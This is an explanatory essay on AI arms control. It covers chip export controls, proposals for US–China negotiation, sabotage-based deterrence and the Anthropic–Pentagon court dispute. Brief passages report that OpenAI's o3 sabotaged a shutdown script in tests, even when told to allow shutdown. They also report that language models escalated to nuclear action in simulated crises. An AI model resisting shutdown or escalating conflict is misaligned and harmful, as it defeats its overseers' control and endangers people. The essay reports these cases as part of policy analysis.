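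Once a war begins, fear of retaliation is a major reason countries follow the rules. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied compliance with the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent cheated, because of pressure from their own institutions.

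Those findings also support the sceptics. Retaliation can deter only violations that the other side detects, and an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one. An army could break the rule for months while its opponent, restrained by courts and journalists, continued to obey. Suspicion could be just as damaging. An army that obeyed the rule would find it hard to prove that a person had approved each attack, so the rule might collapse even if nobody had broken it.

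An unverified rule is more promising when each state would want to follow it anyway. No leader gains much from letting software launch nuclear weapons without permission, and a malfunction could destroy the leader's own country. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must not replace human judgement in nuclear launches, but notes that governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to account. He suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. Rivals could discuss how such safeguards work in general without inspecting each other's command systems.

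Small drones are the opposite case, because autonomy gives an army an immediate advantage. A rule requiring human approval would also do little to prevent the mass killing of civilians with a large drone fleet. A commander could comply with it by approving every target in a city, even though the attack would break the much older ban on deliberately killing civilians.

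## What analysts and technologists conclude should be done

The United States and China have no verifiable agreement on AI weapons, and the Geneva experts have until 2028 to draft a text. Analysts and technologists who want to act sooner, or who expect the talks to fail, have five main proposals: keeping chips and models from rivals, seeking a deal with China, winning the race without a deal, threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, and making society harder to attack. Many support more than one.

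### Keeping chips and models from rivals

In January 2026 the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared people who defend the sales as a way to spread American technology to someone who arms North Korea and then boasts that Boeing made the missile casings.

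Amodei's argument has four premises. Chips are the tightest bottleneck in building powerful AI. China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity. Within those years, somebody will probably build what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of copies of a model that outperforms human experts. And each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever leads at that point may be impossible to catch. Amodei fears that if China leads, its government would command drone swarms that no army could beat and surveillance that could identify every dissident.

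In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the comparison to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called it "lunacy". Patel then offered a milder version, that chips are like enriched uranium because both have good and bad uses. Huang replied, "We're not enriched uranium. It's a chip", and added that China can make such chips itself. He said Patel's logic would also be an objection to selling microprocessors, memory or electricity. According to Tom's Hardware, he also told a Stanford class that comparing his chips to atomic bombs makes no sense.

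Huang thinks China already has enough computing power to do what Amodei fears. It has abundant energy, empty data centres and about half the world's AI researchers, so its companies can make up for older chips by linking more of them. In his view, refusing to sell them chips gives up a huge market and pushes Chinese developers to design their models for Huawei's chips. Those models are often free and spread around the world, so other countries might buy Huawei's chips too. He would prefer American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for.

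Patel objected that extra computing power always helps, because a million copies of a hacking model are more dangerous than a thousand. He also thought Huang's position was contradictory, because if Nvidia's chips are good enough to win the Chinese market, they must offer Chinese developers something that Huawei's do not. Huang accepted that his chips are better and that selling them would add to China's computing power, but he thought the gain to American industry was worth it.

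Anthropic's *2028* (2026) supports Amodei with estimates that Huawei would make only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also answers the claim that export controls drove China to build its own chip industry by noting that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

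Huang is probably right that the controls cannot stop China from training a dangerous model. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. Smuggled chips alone may be enough for dozens of very large training runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the recent improvement in models has come from better methods. That is closer to Huang's view than to Anthropic's May paper, which credited most past gains to more computing power. But researchers need computing power to find better methods, and the controls still limit how many experiments China can run and how many copies of a model it can use at once.

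Developers can also restrict access to their models. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave more than 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic estimated that other developers would match the model within six to 18 months, so the restriction gave defenders some time but could not stop the capability from spreading.

### Negotiating while China is behind

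*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), argues that an American lead is itself dangerous. (The technology investor who considers verification nearly impossible is a different Ferguson.) He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that Chinese leaders have good reason to fear an American cyberattack, and that the risk grows the longer they wait.

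China might respond by taking control of the sea around Taiwan and, with it, most of the supply of advanced chips. Ferguson thinks it could do this without an invasion or even a blockade, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to stop it.

The Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up with the United States, but Ferguson thinks China needs limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He wants the two countries to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb. He also wants American companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

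Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead. It wants that lead to be 12 to 24 months. Ferguson expects such a lead to make Chinese leaders more likely to strike first. Neither view has much evidence, because both depend on how a few people in Beijing would react to a situation they have not faced.

Timing is a more practical problem. If Anthropic's estimate is right, other developers will match Mythos by October 2027, and some may publish their models' weights. Negotiators are unlikely to finish an agreement by then, so they would have to write it for models more capable than Mythos. Ferguson himself doubts that President Trump or his successor has the skill to negotiate such an agreement.

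Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead the technical side of arms control, because diplomats and nuclear inspectors don't have the tools to check AI systems. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflict to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The models were commercial and are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how a modern military system would behave. But they raise a problem that earlier treaties did not have, which is that a government might sign an agreement sincerely and then find that its own software breaks it. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that each country may want its enemies to keep humans in charge of their weapons.

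Analysts also propose research into whether computing power predicts danger better in military AI than in AI generally. If it does, a treaty could limit computing power for military systems without restricting civilian developers. Inspectors would then have to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, which is the task they find hardest.

Fujimoto and Benz accept that inspections can expose military weaknesses, and that states failed for decades to agree on how to verify the ban on biological weapons. They argue that such obstacles make the risks of military AI more urgent. This urgency is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not make an agreement more likely to work.

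### Competing without a treaty

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject negotiation altogether. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and that an inspector would see no difference. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the part containing this argument.

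Dodge and Hochberg see AI as an industrial contest over chips, factories, electricity and engineers. They argue that a treaty would restrain only the United States, because American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody obeyed it in China. China is behind, so they think it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. They conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the means to do the same. They cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs will be half as effective in five to ten years.

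But the inputs Dodge and Hochberg want to control are the part of AI that inspectors can count. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, yet they want strict controls on cloud access and on chips already sold. To enforce those controls, officials would need to know where the chips are and who is using them, much as they would under a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg admit that present enforcement has gaps, citing at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Their best reply is that China cannot veto an inspection in Singapore or Texas.

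Dodge and Hochberg's evidence also weakens the case for speed. They describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 runs out of 100. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that AI is starting to protect itself. If so, a country that won the race could still lose control of its AI, and hurrying would leave it less time to discover the problem.

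Amodei agrees with them about chips but not about international rules. He wants democracies to build a taboo against the worst uses of AI, and would treat some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity.

### Threatening sabotage

Deterrence does not need China's consent either. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a version of it in *Superintelligence Strategy* called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

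Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that controlled a superintelligent system could dominate all others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore feel they had to stop any state from building one. They could begin with spying and secret tampering with the training run, then escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies and finally to missiles. Large data centres are hard to hide or defend, so each state should expect its own attempt to fail and therefore hold back. They think rivals are already in roughly this position, and they recommend making it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states, so they share part of Amodei's position.

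Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment after an attack, and a few surviving warheads are enough. Sabotage has to succeed beforehand. A simple inequality shows how demanding this is. A bid for dominance is worth making if

(1 − s)G > sC

where s is the chance that sabotage stops it, G is the gain from success and C is the cost of failure. If a government thinks the gain is ten times the cost, sabotage has to work more than ten times in eleven, or about 91 per cent of the time, to deter it. Suppose its rivals would notice 95 per cent of such projects and could stop 95 per cent of those they noticed. They would stop only 90 per cent overall, and the government would go ahead. It could also repair the damage and try again.

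The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an "observability problem". Dangerous training runs become harder to detect as training gets more efficient. A government could miss a real bid for dominance or bomb a data centre that was doing something harmless. Defenders reply that spies inside a laboratory learn much more than satellites do, and that a threat can deter without being certain to work. Both points are fair, but an uncertain threat deters less if the prize is as large as Hendrycks and his co-authors believe.

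Amodei doubts that even nuclear weapons would deter a country with a large lead in AI. Such a country might use AI to find an enemy's submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. It might also gain control of another country through surveillance and propaganda, without giving that country a clear reason to retaliate. Deterrence by sabotage also lacks a clear trigger, because there is no obvious moment when ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. If each side expects sabotage, Ferguson's fear of a Chinese move against Taiwan becomes more plausible, since taking control of the chip factories would do more lasting damage than attacking one data centre.

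### Making society harder to attack

The other four positions all depend on who has the most capable AI. *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, puts more weight on what happens after a dangerous capability has spread. They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive, partly because AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

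In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against trying to stop AI from spreading, because such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies and governments. If a dangerous model leaks anyway, a society that relied on keeping it secret has no other protection. Defenders can instead block an attack at its later steps. An email filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

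Ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all of the AI-assisted cyberattacks that Britain's cybersecurity centre saw in autumn 2026. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers. The makers of the Firefox browser had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic says they fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

Ferguson quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan on the main difficulty, which is that an attacker needs to find only one flaw while a defender has to find and repair them all. This disadvantage matters less if defenders get the best models first. Amodei's position and Kapoor's are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit, because a six-month restriction is useful if defenders use the time to repair flaws.

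Resilience is less convincing against biological weapons. Amodei argues that a disease spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require large numbers of people to organise quickly. Much of the harm would come before they could respond, so he relies mainly on preventing the attack. He is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks, which he also thinks are much less likely to kill people. Supporters of resilience can answer that prevention does not have to mean restricting models, since companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check their customers and refuse dangerous requests. But those checks would have to work everywhere, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

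### What the disagreements are about

| Question | Type of disagreement | Who disagrees | What might help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more dangerous would extra chips make China? | Fact | Amodei and Huang | What Chinese companies achieve with the chips they have |
| Would an American lead make China negotiate or strike? | Fact, but about the future | Anthropic and Niall Ferguson | China's behaviour as the gap changes |
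| Could inspectors verify limits on AI? | Feasibility | Fujimoto and Benz, and Dodge and Hochberg | Joint trials of monitoring equipment |
| Could rivals detect and stop a bid for dominance? | Feasibility | Hendrycks and Arnold | Very little, since states hide both abilities |
| Could defenders keep up with attackers? | Feasibility | Kapoor and Amodei, mainly on biology | Repair times and emergency exercises |
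| Which country should lead in AI? | Power | Amodei and the Chinese government | No evidence can settle it |
| Who may limit how an army uses a model? | Power | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Courts and legislatures can decide it |

People who argue about facts are often disagreeing about who should hold power. If Huawei made ten times as many chips as Amodei expects, he would have to admit that export controls achieve less, but he would still not want the Chinese government to lead in AI. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that inspections would work, but they also assume that the United States should stay ahead, so better inspection technology might not persuade them to accept equal limits.

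### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over control of an AI model reached the courts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

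Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon was using its model. It relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow them, much as parties to a treaty without inspectors rely on one another. Even so, in the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for the second. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told him that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave him three days to agree to drop the restrictions. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act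 to compel it to provide Claude without them. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. Anthropic challenged the designations in courts in California and Washington.

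| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Blocks one designation for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to pause the other |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Rules that the government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

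The appeals court said in April that the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than how the Pentagon secured AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. The United States was then at war with Iran. According to press reports, the armed forces were using Claude there as part of a targeting system. Ferguson quotes these reports but thinks they are exaggerated.

The government argued that Anthropic's power to influence its own models was a security risk. In the California case, it first argued that Anthropic could secretly access a model after delivering it, but later backed away from this. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only its claim that it could not trust a company that criticised it in public, and Lin ruled that the constitution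 did not allow it to punish Anthropic for that criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

The appeals court in Washington applied a different law, passed in 2018 to protect government supply chains. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models could be a reason. A developer has such influence even without a back door, because it decides how to train each new version. The Pentagon therefore faces a problem much like an arms inspector's. It can test a model from Anthropic or any other company, but it cannot tell from the weights everything the model will do.

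The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. The California ruling rejected Hegseth's much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal that ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, since the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the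 executive since 2018.

### Whether such a technology can stay in private hands

Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons is awkward for his own company. If selling AI chips to a rival is like selling it nuclear weapons, a government may reasonably ask why a private company should own the most capable models and set terms for the army's use of them. The United States did not give companies such control over nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government ownership of all fissile material and almost all the plants that made it. Companies could build power reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964, but they have never been free to decide who gets nuclear weapons.

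Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it switch to another supplier. He also ranks AI companies just below governments among the groups that might misuse powerful AI to seize power. The companies have the models, the data centres and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of people. He wants outsiders to watch them closely, and suggests that the companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile weapons.

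But Amodei also fears what a government could do with the same technology. A handful of people might be able to command an army of drones, without needing soldiers who could refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. He therefore thinks fully autonomous weapons may need oversight from branches of government other than the executive. A company that refuses to supply a model provides a small but unreliable check on the executive. Nobody elected the company's managers, they may change their minds, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that asks for no limits.

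The limits of a contract for all lawful uses depend on what "lawful" means. The Pentagon's own policy does not require a person to approve each target, so such a contract could include autonomous weapons. Amodei thinks the government could probably also record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could now sort the recordings to map people's political loyalties. He would support a new law, or even a constitutional amendment, against such abuses. Congress could write similar limits for weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It has stated such a principle for nuclear orders but not for drones.
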